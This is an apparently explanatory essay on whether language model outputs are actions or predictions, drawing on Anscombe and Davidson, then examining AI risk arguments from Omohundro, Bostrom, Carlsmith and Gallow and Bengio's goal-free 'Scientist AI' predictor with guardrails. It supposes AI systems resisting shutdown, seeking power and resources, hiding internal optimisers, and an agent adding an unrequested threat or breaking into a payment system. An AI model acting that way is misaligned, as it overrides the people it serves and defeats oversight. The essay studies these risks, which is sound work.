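# When a Language Model's Outputs Count as Actions and When They Are Only Predictions

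## Actions, predictions and language models: the basic ideas

A language model is a computer program that estimates, for any stretch of text, what text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do newer programs that send email, run code and spend money on a user's behalf. Philosophers of action have long asked what distinguishes the things people do, such as raising an arm, from the things that merely happen to them or in them, such as an arm jerking upwards. We can similarly ask whether a language model's output is something the system does, or only a forecast of text that other people and programs then use. The answer matters to several debates, including the one over whether AI agents are dangerous, where the usual arguments assume a system that pursues goals.

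### How a language model produces text

The core of a language model is an artificial neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain its workings for philosophers. The network does not handle words directly. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and for any sequence of tokens it computes how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one:

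P(tᵢ | t₁, t₂, …, tᵢ₋₁)

This is the probability that token t appears in place i, given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be".

To turn the network's list of probabilities into text, a separate step picks one token from the list, usually by a weighted random draw, so a token with probability 0.6 is picked about six times in ten. The program adds this token to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back into the network, which computes a new list. This repeats until a token that marks the end is picked. A hundred-word email takes a hundred rounds or more, and the network itself outputs only probabilities in each round.

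The weights come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over text from websites, books and code, often trillions of words in total. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The result is a base model, which Millière and Buckner call a "highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Given a question, a base model may answer it, or it may continue with more questions, since many web pages are lists of questions.

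Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on a curated set of prompts with good replies, which teaches it the format of a conversation. Then people rank replies, and further training adjusts the weights so that the model produces more of the kind they rank highly, meaning helpful, honest and harmless ones. Many recent models also learn, in another stage, to write out a chain of reasoning before the answer.

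After further training, the model still assigns probabilities to possible next words, draws one and adds it to the sequence, but the probabilities mean something different. In a base model, the probability of "refund" is an estimate of how often text like this continues with "refund". After training on rankings, it also reflects how strongly the training has favoured that word as part of a good reply, and it may not be an accurate forecast for any body of text.

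Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that because developers pretrain language models to minimise error in predicting the next token, predicting tokens is all the models do. This inference leaves out post-training and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. Rejecting it removes a quick argument for the predictor account, the view that a language model only estimates which text is likely to come next, but gives no positive reason to think that a model acts.

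A scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that lets its outputs have effects beyond the screen. Typically the scaffold lists the available tools in the model's input, along with the format for calling each one. A call to a mail tool, for example, might be the tool's name followed by an address, a subject line and a message. When the model's output fits the format, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Some scaffolds also keep notes from one session to the next. Most of what companies now sell as AI "agents" is a language model inside a program with tools and some kind of memory.

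### What philosophers mean by an action

A fire burning a log, a cat stalking a bird and a person knitting a sweater are all doing something, in a broad sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* starts from cases like these to set the third apart, because most philosophers of action have tried to explain intentional human action. Wittgenstein posed their problem by asking what is left over when we subtract the fact that a man's arm goes up from the fact that he raises it.

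Most later theories start from the American philosopher Donald Davidson's answer. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson called this pair of desire and belief a primary reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes it as a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, plus a belief that this action is of that kind. Davidson added that the primary reason must also cause the action. Larry might also have wanted a cream soda and known that Gus sells them, but if he went for the haircut, his desire for the soda doesn't explain the trip. Davidson thought that only causation could account for the difference between a reason Larry merely had and the reason he acted on.

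The second part of Davidson's view is that one event can have several descriptions and be intentional under some but not others. Suppose a woman flips a switch, which turns on the light, which alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. For Davidson, flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same event, which is intentional under the first two descriptions but not the third. Alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the event is intentional under another description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents the general rule that an event is an action if and only if it is intentional under at least one true description. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this way of extending an action to include its results the accordion effect. It applies only when there is an action to extend. If a sleeper's arm flops onto the switch,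 the light comes on and the burglar runs, but the sleeper has performed no action.

A reason can cause a movement without making it intentional, as an example from Davidson shows. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of them. This thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief would make sense of letting go, and they caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. Causal theories therefore require that reasons cause the movement "in the right way", and philosophers have not agreed on what that means. Some proposals require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A man who lets go on purpose would open his hands differently if the rope were sticky, while the unnerved climber would not. Harry Frankfurt asked instead whether something guides the movement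 while it is happening, rather than only setting it off. A similar difficulty arises with language models. Every output has internal causes, and the hard part is to say whether any of them works as a reason does.

In *Intention*, the book that founded the modern philosophy of action, Anscombe (1957) holds that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes three senses of the question. If someone announces that the cafeteria is serving french fries, "Why?" can ask for evidence, such as a sign that said so. If the lights in the house went out, it asks for a cause, such as a blown fuse. If a man suddenly left a lecture, it can ask for his reason for acting, such as needing more coffee. Anscombe means this last sense.

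The reply "I did not know I was doing that" shows that Anscombe's question "Why?" does not apply. So does any reply which shows that the person found out what they were doing only by watching. "For no particular reason" does not show this, because the question can apply even when the person has no particular reason. Anscombe uses the term "practical knowledge" for the knowledge that people have of their own intentional actions without observing themselves.

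Her main example is a man moving his arm up and down to work a pump handle. If we ask why he is moving his arm, the answer is that he is pumping water. If we ask why he is pumping, the answer is that he is filling the house's water tank. If we ask why he is filling it, the answer is that the water is poisoned and he means to kill the people who live there. Each answer redescribes the same action by its purpose, and together they show how his means and ends are ordered. He may also be casting a funny shadow on the rock behind him. That description is just as true, but if he never noticed the shadow, he has no reason to give for casting it.

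Anscombe and Davidson disagree about whether reasons are ordinary causes, but both tie action to acting for a reason, and both wrote with adult humans in mind. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that this starting point makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), traces part of this difficulty to an older argument that action requires reason and reason requires language, which excludes animals and infants. Language models are an odd test of that argument because they have language but it is doubtful whether they have purposes, whereas a cat seems to have purposes without language.

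Wong also distinguishes the question of whether a system can act at all from the question of whether a given stretch of its behaviour is an exercise of its agency or something that merely happens to it. Nobody asks whether healthy adults can act, so philosophers have gone straight to the second question. Wong argues that with AI we have to start with whether the system can act, although we can hardly answer that without some idea of what its actions would be if it had any. Wong points out that being able to distinguish between learned outputs and outputs caused by a glitch in the circuit does not show that the system is active, in any substantial way, in producing the learned ones.

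### Predictions, intentions and the shopping list

Anscombe opens her book by contrasting two sentences with the same grammar. "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention, while "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction. Some sentences, such as her example "I am going to fail this exam", can be either. Speaks distinguishes the two uses by asking how the student would back the sentence up. If the student says "I've failed every other one in this class", he is giving evidence for a prediction. If he says he wants to annoy his parents, he is expressing an intention and giving a reason for finding failure attractive. A stubborn student might seem to give evidence for an intention by replying "Because I always do what I want", but Speaks notes that this is evidence only if we assume he already intends to fail.

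Anscombe allows a sentence about the future to be both a prediction and an expression of intention. She declines to build on the intuitive contrast between the two, and she defines "prediction" broadly enough to include orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future. Near the end of the book she adds that a prediction is an expression of intention when her question "Why?" applies to it. So even if someone proved that a language model's output is, in some good sense, a prediction, on her account it could still be an expression of intention. A sceptic would have to show separately that the question "Why?" does not apply.

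In the book's most famous passage, a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. Suppose the shopper's list has butter on it, but he comes home with margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list would not correct it. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and changing the word does correct it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes the passage in full, including the detail that it makes no difference whether the man wrote his list himself or got it from his wife. His own list expresses an intention and hers has the role of an order, but in both cases a mismatch is a mistake in the shopping.

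Later philosophers drew a general distinction from this example and called it direction of fit. A belief or a forecast, like the detective's list, is meant to match the world and ought to change if it doesn't. With an intention, as with the shopper's list, the world has to change to match it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) treats "direction of fit" as the present-day name for Anscombe's point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on her rejects that reading, which it dates to John Searle's work of 1975. It takes the passage to concern two ways of knowing what happens (by recording it and by doing it), not two kinds of mental state. Frost (2012), in a doctoral dissertation on the distinction, calls direction of fit "a hopeless idea" that rests on misguided intuitions of symmetry. These objections are aimed at direction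 of fit as a theory of the mind. They do not affect the test in the example, which is to ask whether the words or the facts are at fault when the two don't match.

By this test, pretraining is like the detective's list. The text already exists, and where the network's probabilities disagree with it, the algorithm changes the weights, not the text. Generation is harder to classify, because when the loop produces a new sentence, there is usually no existing sentence that it could have got wrong. Training on rankings seems closer to the shopper's case, since a poor reply counts as poor work and not as a false record. But the people who rank the replies set the standard, so the nearest thing in Anscombe's story is the list the shopper's wife gave him. The fact that an output has to meet somebody's standard does not yet show that the system that produced it has an intention.

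### One email, produced three ways

This email to a shop helps to distinguish these ideas: "Hello, I bought a kettle from you on 3 March and it stopped working after two days. Please refund the £40 I paid. Marta Klein." A language model could produce these words in at least three settings.

(a) A base model receives the first page of a short story, in which Marta comes home, finds that her new kettle doesn't work, opens her laptop and starts to type. The model continues the story, and the continuation contains the email.

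(b) A real Marta asks a chat assistant to draft a message to the shop, and the reply contains the email. She can send it, change it or close the window.

(c) Marta asks an assistant to get her money back, and the assistant has access to her mail account. The model outputs a call to the mail tool containing the same words, the scaffold runs the tool, and the message reaches the shop's inbox a few seconds later.

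In case (a), if someone asks why the words "Please refund" are there, the obvious answer cites evidence that stories with this opening tend to continue this way. Marta's wish to get her £40 back is a reason for acting, but she is a character and has that wish only in the story. (On the simulator account, a model generates characters who may be agents without being an agent itself.) No shop has received a request. If the opening came from a real book in which Marta goes on to demand a new kettle, one could say that the model had got the continuation wrong, just as the detective gets the shopping wrong.

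The email's wording can mislead readers about whether anyone is making a statement or a request. "It stopped working after two days" is a statement, which ought to match the facts, while "Please refund the £40" is a request, which the shop is supposed to fulfil. So the email has both directions of fit in all three cases, including the story. These directions of fit are part of the sentences' meaning, which is the same whether or not anyone is using them to state or request something.

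In case (b), the natural answer to "Why?" is instead "because Marta asked for a draft". This sounds like a reason, but it could equally be a cause, since her prompt made those tokens probable. If the system performs any action here, the right description of it is "drafting an email", not "asking for a refund". Marta is the one who asks for the refund, if she presses send. If the draft says £45, she will treat that as a fault in the draft and have it corrected, much as the wife in Anscombe's story would complain about the margarine.

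In case (c), "asking the shop for a refund" describes something that has happened, and the shop may pay. We can also give a chain of reasons like the pumping man's: the system called the mail tool to send the email, sent the email to ask for a refund, and asked for the refund to get Marta her £40. But these may be only Marta's reasons and not the system's, and it is unclear how far along the chain the system could follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *G. E. M. Anscombe (1919—2001)* illustrates the limit with a baby who rings the bell that opens the New York Stock Exchange. The baby might intend to ring the bell, but it cannot intend to open the exchange, because it has no idea that financial dealings exist. By the same reasoning, an output could be intentional as a call to a tool without being intentional as a request for money.

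Consequences alone cannot settle whether the output in case (c) is an action, though they are much of the reason it seems like one. A holiday auto-reply also sends email, and nobody asks for its reasons. Or suppose that, by mistake, someone runs the story in case (a) through a program that sends any email it finds in a text. The shop would receive the same request and might refund the same £40, although the model had only continued a story. On Davidson's view, the refund would not count as something the model did, because the model would have performed no action to which the refund could be attributed.

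How the network works does not settle the question either. In all three cases it computes probabilities one token at a time, and concluding from this alone that case (c) is only a forecast would repeat the redescription fallacy. The drafting assistant and the sending assistant could be the same model with the same weights, so the only difference between (b) and (c) would be some ordinary software and a password. It is hard to believe that adding a mail program could turn a forecast into an action. But in (c) the shop gets a letter it would not otherwise have got, and Marta, who has not read it, may be surprised to learn what it says, so it is also hard to believe that nobody has done anything new.

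## What arguments about dangerous AI agents assume

People have different reasons for asking whether an AI system acted, and a good answer depends on the reason. Suppose the assistant that emails the shop from Marta's account writes that her kettle "stopped working after two days", when in fact she dropped it. If the shop pays and later learns the truth, a court might ask who is responsible for the loss. It could blame Marta, or the company that sold the assistant, without deciding whether the model did anything. If the law defines fraud by intent, the court would apply the legal test of intent, which may not match any philosopher's. The shop's owner might ask whether the system deceived her, which seems to depend on whether it had information that the sentence was false and produced it in order to mislead. She might also ask whether the system asserted the sentence or only passed it on for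 Marta, as an interpreter would.

Someone who fears losing control of AI would want to know whether the system would look for another way to get the £40 if the shop refused to pay, and whether it would obstruct a person who tried to stop it. A program that silently broke into the shop's payment system would assert nothing, yet it is what this person fears. A faulty spreadsheet can leave a company responsible for a large loss, but nobody fears that it will resist deletion. So a test that suits a court or a philosopher of language may be the wrong one for judging danger, and we have to look at what the arguments about danger assume.

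### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argued that we can predict some of what a very intelligent AI would do without knowing what it wants. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* sets out the reasoning with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. The reasoning begins with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). Sia might want to calculate as many digits of π as possible, or to put the Nike logo on the moon. Either way, Sia is more likely to succeed if it keeps existing, so it has a reason to keep people from switching it off. Bostrom's other examples of widely useful means are keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, developing technology and acquiring resources. The instrumental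 convergence thesis is that agents with very different goals will pursue these same means.

We can spell out the argument for danger in six steps:

1. Sia has a final goal.
2. Sia selects what it does by how well it expects the results to serve that goal.
3. Surviving, keeping the goal and gaining resources would help with almost any goal.
4. Sia knows enough about its situation to recognise this.
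5. So Sia will try to survive, keep its goal and gain resources, even if humans object.
6. Sia is capable enough to succeed.

The argument requires a system whose goal influences which outputs it produces, based on their expected results. Containing a description of a goal is not enough, since a novel can describe a villain's goal without pursuing it. The system also needs a model of the world that includes its own situation, because it cannot try to prevent a shutdown without representing shutdowns.

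Persistence is harder to define. The goal arguably has to last from one run to the next, even if memory doesn't. Survival seems useless to a system that stops after one answer, but two copies of a model with the same weights could still work towards the same goal without communicating.

### An argument in six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a more careful version that does not depend on superintelligence or on an agent with one simple goal. It has six premises, and each takes the earlier ones as given:

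1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
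5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith at first put the probability that all six hold at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

The argument depends heavily on the three properties in its opening premise. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models represent the effects of gaining and keeping power reasonably well. As a rough test, Carlsmith suggests that a strategically aware system could work out about as well as a human what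 would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and would use that knowledge in its plans.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans agentically, but its model of the world covers only the board. Thermostats and forest fires do not plan, even though a fire spreads reliably. Carlsmith also considers a text predictor that receives the words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan:" and writes one. It has generated a plan, but it has not planned agentically unless it selected the words to promote an objective of its own. Similarly, if the base model continues the story about Marta by having her plot to rob the shop, it has produced a plot, but the plot is not yet a means to any objective of the model's own.

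On the other hand, Carlsmith explicitly counts systems that can only answer questions as possible agents. This affects how we compare Marta's drafting assistant with the one that sends email. Access to a mail account increases the damage a system can do, but it doesn't give the system a goal. A drafting assistant that chose its wording to steer Marta would be closer to agentic planning than one that sent email without trying to steer anyone.

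Carlsmith treats the link between planning and power-seeking as an empirical hypothesis, not as part of what it means to be an agent. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power only to town A during certain storms. This AI causes harm without trying to take over more computers or stop engineers from overriding it. Perhaps training could produce planners that never consider such steps, but he thinks this would be a "delicate dance", since the system would have to ignore options that are useful according to its own model of the world. As an early sign of convergence, he cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The rewards depended only on seeing and staying hidden, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, and the hiders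 learned to lock ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith admits that it is unclear how much planning this involved, but the experiment shows that training can produce resource-grabbing that nobody directly rewarded.

### What the arguments need, and what they don't

Taken together, the two arguments rely on five properties.

| Property | Why the arguments need it | What would not be enough |
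|---|---|---|
| A goal | Power has to be useful for something | A goal that belongs only to a character in the text |
| Outputs selected for their effects | The goal has to influence behaviour | Writing out a plan on request |
| A broad model of the world | The system has to recognise what power and shutdown would bring about | A model of a game board |
| Persistence | The goal has to last as long as the plan does | A preference that vanishes after one word |
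| Capability | The system has to be able to get its way against opposition | Ordinary skill at harmless tasks |

None of these is intention in the full human sense. Carlsmith requires only that a system do something "close enough" to planning for us to predict its behaviour on that basis. Its objectives need not be simple, constant or explicitly represented. By this standard he counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and plans moves with it, as an agentic planner, though it cannot answer Anscombe's question "Why?" by giving a reason for a move. The risk arguments do assume one feature of human intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that intentions have a kind of inertia. Once I intend to go shopping, I stop weighing up whether to go and start looking for my keys, unless something gives me a reason to reconsider. A plan with many steps needs some stability like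 this, but a program could have it without doing anything we would call making up its mind.

The premises do not require practical knowledge either, which is the knowledge people have, without observing themselves, of what they are doing. A strategically aware system has to know what it can do and what would happen if it did it. If it learned this entirely by reading its own activity logs, it would lack the knowledge that, on Anscombe's view, marks intentional action, but it would be no safer. The premises also do not require consciousness. A planner that felt nothing could still plan to prevent its own shutdown, although whether AI systems can suffer matters morally, as Carlsmith acknowledges.

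Establishing whether a language model acts intentionally, in Anscombe's or Davidson's sense, when it sends Marta's email would not tell us whether it is dangerous. A small child, for example, performs intentional actions and can often say why, but has no strategic awareness worth worrying about.

### Whether useful power is power that agents seek

Gallow objects to the move from step 3 of the argument about Sia to step 5. Power could be useful to Sia if Sia had it, without Sia being likely to seek it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the money more than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. Bostrom's official statement of the thesis conflates the two claims by connecting them with the word "implying". Gallow suspects that people who say an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power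 often defend the easier claim about usefulness and then rely on the harder one about behaviour.

Even the claim that power is useful depends on what "power" means. If it means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, then power is useful by definition, but so is anything else that helps with some goal and has no drawbacks. If it means having more options, power isn't always useful, because more options take longer to consider and having them may make other people resentful.

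Gallow then tests the claim about behaviour with decision theory. Let D(W) be a number for how well Sia's desires would be satisfied if the world turned out to be W, and let P_A(W) be the probability of W if Sia does A. The expected utility of A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

with the sum running over all possible worlds. A rational Sia does whatever has the highest expected utility. We don't know what Sia wants, so Gallow treats the desires as a random draw from all possible desires, with no world favoured over any other. For any two acts with different expected consequences, it then turns out that Sia is as likely to prefer the one as the other. This is because each set of desires that favours buying more computers has a mirror image, with likes and dislikes reversed, that favours not buying them, and the random draw makes the two equally likely. Our ignorance of Sia's goals therefore gives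 us no reason to expect it to buy the computers.

Part of the thesis still holds. When there are more than two acts to choose from, Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. It is also biased towards keeping its desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards acts that leave it with more choices later. For example, if one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice among three, and Sia's desires are random, its favourite of the four outcomes is behind the second door three times out of four. Gallow stresses that a bias towards having more choices is not the same as a bias towards survival or resources, though they will overlap in some decisions. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default.

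This objection seems to me to refute the idea that we can infer from an AI's intelligence that it will seek power while knowing nothing about its goals. But developers do not pick an AI's goals at random.

Developers train systems to complete tasks for people, and money, access and computing time help with many such tasks. Whether a given system pursues them depends on the drawbacks of doing so, which Carlsmith also accepts. Most people, he writes, would never try to start a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. For a more capable agent, more opportunities may be as easy to take as the cheque. Gallow warns that this argument also assumes something about the agent's desires, because a drawback is something the agent does not want. The dispute therefore depends on facts about particular systems, and Gallow calls for more empirical work.

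Other critics dispute individual parts of the thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny even that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it isn't a failure to take the means to any goal the agent has. Gallow, by contrast, finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means, and that neither of two existing accounts supports the frightening conclusion. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. States also seek power, but most don't destroy every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people living in rival states.

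### Long tasks and "wanting"

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that Sia has desires, though he notes that plenty of technology does useful work without any. Some AI safety researchers would support the assumption by arguing that being good at long tasks is nearly the same thing as having wants. A long task, such as designing and building a new kind of power plant, keeps going wrong in ways that nobody foresaw. A plan that covered every possible surprise would be far too large to write in advance, so a system that finishes the job has to keep finding ways around obstacles and back to the target. These researchers use "want" to mean only that pattern of behaviour, whatever is going on inside the system. When they first made the argument, language models were poor at long tasks and also seemed to want very little, which they saw as consistent with their view. Models have since become much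 better at long tasks, so it matters more whether the argument is sound.

Critics reply that the meaning of "want" changes during the argument. A model that is very good at answering "Which action would get the most X?" may be just as good at answering the same question about Y. If we connect its answers about X to tools, the resulting system will pursue X stubbornly, so it wants X in the behavioural sense. But we can make it want Y by changing the prompt. The risk arguments assume a want that people cannot easily change and that might lead a system to undermine their tests. The impossibility of planning everything in advance does not settle the matter either, because we could ask the model again after every surprise.

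Chess programs are a similar example. They persist in steering towards checkmate from almost any position, despite their opponents' best efforts. But they do nothing if someone tips over the board, because their model of the world covers only the game.

Defenders reasonably reply that the loop that repeatedly queries the model and acts on its answers has a goal in the sense that matters, even if the model itself has none. People also have an incentive to give such loops more freedom, since waiting for human help at every obstacle slows them down.

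On balance, the argument seems right that a system that completes long tasks despite unexpected events must, as a whole, select its outputs for their effects for as long as the task lasts. It does not follow that the goal outlasts the task, or that the system would protect the goal from a new prompt. But an agent may be dangerous even if neither is true. If someone tries to switch off an agent while it is still working on Marta's £40 refund, the shutdown is one more obstacle to getting the refund. Even a goal that lasts one afternoon could be enough for the agent to resist shutdown that afternoon, if its model of the world includes the off switch and nothing in its training or instructions rules out resistance.

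### A predictor without goals

If goals are the source of the danger, one response is to build a capable system that has none. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors have developed this idea under the name Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do) and goal-directedness. In their view, an AI poses a risk of loss of control only if it has all three. Their design keeps intelligence, sharply limits affordances and tries to eliminate goal-directedness.

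Bengio and colleagues define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns to fit its data has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its developers arbitrarily gave one class twice as much weight as another. By this definition, a base model is not goal-directed, although post-training usually makes it so. Bengio and colleagues still do not regard base models as safe, because human text is full of people pursuing goals, and a model that continues such text may behave like a self-interested or deceptive person. A scaffold can also use a base model in a goal-directed way by writing a goal into the prompt and asking at each step what someone with that goal would do.

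The Scientist AI would estimate how probable it is that a statement about the world is true, rather than predict text in the ordinary sense. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the step that makes this possible epistemic contextualisation. Marta's complaint would enter the training data as "Marta wrote that her kettle stopped working after two days", rather than as the bare claim that it did. Whether the kettle stopped working is then a separate, unobserved matter. Marta may have written the complaint because it did, or because she dropped the kettle and wants her money back. The predictor would learn to weigh such explanations, whereas a base model would learn to write more complaints like hers.

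The ideal answer to every question is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a prior and updating it on the data:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is a fixed dataset with n examples, and the formula gives the probability of y in context x. The predictor is a neural network that approximates this probability. Each well-formed question has only one correct answer, so accurate prediction leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects.

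The central requirement is what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training. Developers may train the predictor only on how well it fits the fixed data. They may not reward it, or pick one version over another, because of what happened after people used its predictions. The predictor can still forecast consequences. Suppose a scaffold drafts two refund emails and queries the predictor for the probability that the shop will pay in response to each. The predictor outputs 60% for the first and 70% for the second, so the scaffold sends the second. The scaffold's code, which people can read, selected that email for its effects. The predictor would have output 60% for the second email if the evidence had supported that number. The design also rules out memory between queries, so the predictor cannot store a plan.

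*AI Safety* (2026) gives a more consequential example of the same division of labour, in which a scaffold proposes to deploy a software patch and the predictor estimates what the patch would do. The predictor can also serve as a guardrail. Before each action, the scaffold queries it for the probability of specified harms and does not act if the estimate is too high.

What if training produced a dangerous predictor anyway? Bengio and colleagues do not try to define intention, but they suggest that it has a recognisable statistical signature, namely reliably bringing about results that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. A predictor that helped to cause a catastrophe from behind a guardrail would have to underestimate the danger again and again, in ways that fitted together. They prove that, under their assumptions,

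probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors that fit the data about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. The argument for a small R is that uncoordinated errors rarely combine into a plot. The argument for a small C is that training receives no signal about consequences, so nothing directly leads it to favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that training does respond to. The theorem does not rule this out, though a test for it has been proposed.

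The easiest way to restore agency is to add it from outside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with some goal would do, carrying out the answers and feeding in the results. The 2026 version excludes the safety of agentic scaffolds built on the predictor from its guarantee. Carlsmith had already described a deliberate version, in which a company automates its chief executive's job with several modest programs. One generates plans, a second predicts earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system works toward higher earnings for the company, although no single program does.

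Goals might also arise within the predictor itself. Carlsmith suggests that training a system hard enough to predict text might produce internal planning that nobody asked for, because planning what to attend to and which line of reasoning to follow also helps with prediction. Bengio and colleagues consider a similar worry, that the predictor's weights might contain a hidden optimiser. They reply that it would either be visible in the explanations the system has to give for its answers or require coordinated errors that their bound makes unlikely. They admit that this check might miss beliefs the network cannot put into words. A predictor might also make its forecasts come true by influencing people. The design addresses this partly by asking the predictor about situations in which its answer has no effect.

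Finally, developers could relax the rules and train the predictor on how well its answers worked out in the world. As the Scientist AI paper notes, this would restore the pressure that the design is meant to remove. Developers would be tempted to do it anyway, because feedback from results is one of the most effective ways to make a system useful. They already use such feedback to train many of the language models that now run as agents, so the safety argument for the Scientist AI does not apply to those models.

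## Choosing which system is being judged

In the Scientist AI example, the scaffold chose the refund email, or at least the scaffold and the predictor together did, but the predictor alone did not. Whether "the AI" chose it therefore depends on which system is meant. The same difficulty comes up with ordinary AI agents, where it is easier to miss because people call the whole product by the model's name. "Claude asked for a refund" could be a claim about the model's weights, the polite character it plays, the program with access to a mailbox, or the company that trained the model.

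### Who threatened the shop?

Suppose that in case (c) the assistant adds a sentence Marta did not ask for: "If you have not paid by Friday, I will report you to the consumer authority." On Davidson's view, the threat belongs to whatever had the desire and belief that caused it in the right way. On Anscombe's view, it belongs to whatever we can sensibly ask "Why?". There are at least six candidates for the agent that made the threat.

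The first candidate is the network, meaning the file of weights. Thousands of people may be using the same file at once, and one of them may be the shop's owner, whose assistant is writing back to refuse. If every output counted as the network's action, the network would be both demanding and refusing the same £40. That makes sense only if the network has some further goal that both letters serve, such as satisfying whoever gives the instructions.

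Judging a single run of the network, from the prompt to the last token of one conversation, avoids this problem because Marta's demand for the money and the shop's refusal come from different runs. The threat could count as an action of Marta's run if something that works like a want for the £40 formed during the run and shaped the words, even if the run was over by the afternoon.

The character is the speaker that the text portrays, here a diligent assistant writing in Marta's name. Fictional characters such as Sherlock Holmes have reasons for what they do, but they don't act in the real world. For an output to count as a character's real action, the network would have to represent the character's wants, and that representation would have to help produce the output.

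People who describe what Claude or ChatGPT is "like" usually mean something more lasting, the post-trained assistant. This is the network's tendency, after post-training, to produce one particular character across conversations. The threat would be attributable to the assistant if a stable trait, such as a readiness to push hard for users, explained it.

The scaffolded system is the network together with its scaffold. Without a mail tool, the network can write a threat but cannot threaten the shop. The threat would count as the whole system's action if its parts together produced it as a step towards the refund.

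Finally, we can judge Marta, the company that wrote the assistant's instructions, and the developers who trained the model. Marta wanted her money back and did not mean to threaten anyone. If the assistant is only a tool, she threatened the shop without intending to, much as the woman at the light switch alerted the burglar. If the assistant is an agent, it is more natural to say that it made the threat on her behalf. So we can't always settle what the people did before settling what the machine did. More than one party can also have made the same threat, just as a bank and its clerk can both have sent the same letter.

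### The network as a predictor

The predictor account starts from how pretraining scores a network. At each position, the algorithm looks up the probability q that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log q, which is small for a confident correct forecast and very large for a confident wrong one. Suppose that after a certain opening the next word is "refund" 70% of the time and "replacement" the other 30%. If the network gives "refund" a probability of q, its average penalty is

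L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7, so the penalty is lowest when the network outputs the true frequency. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule.

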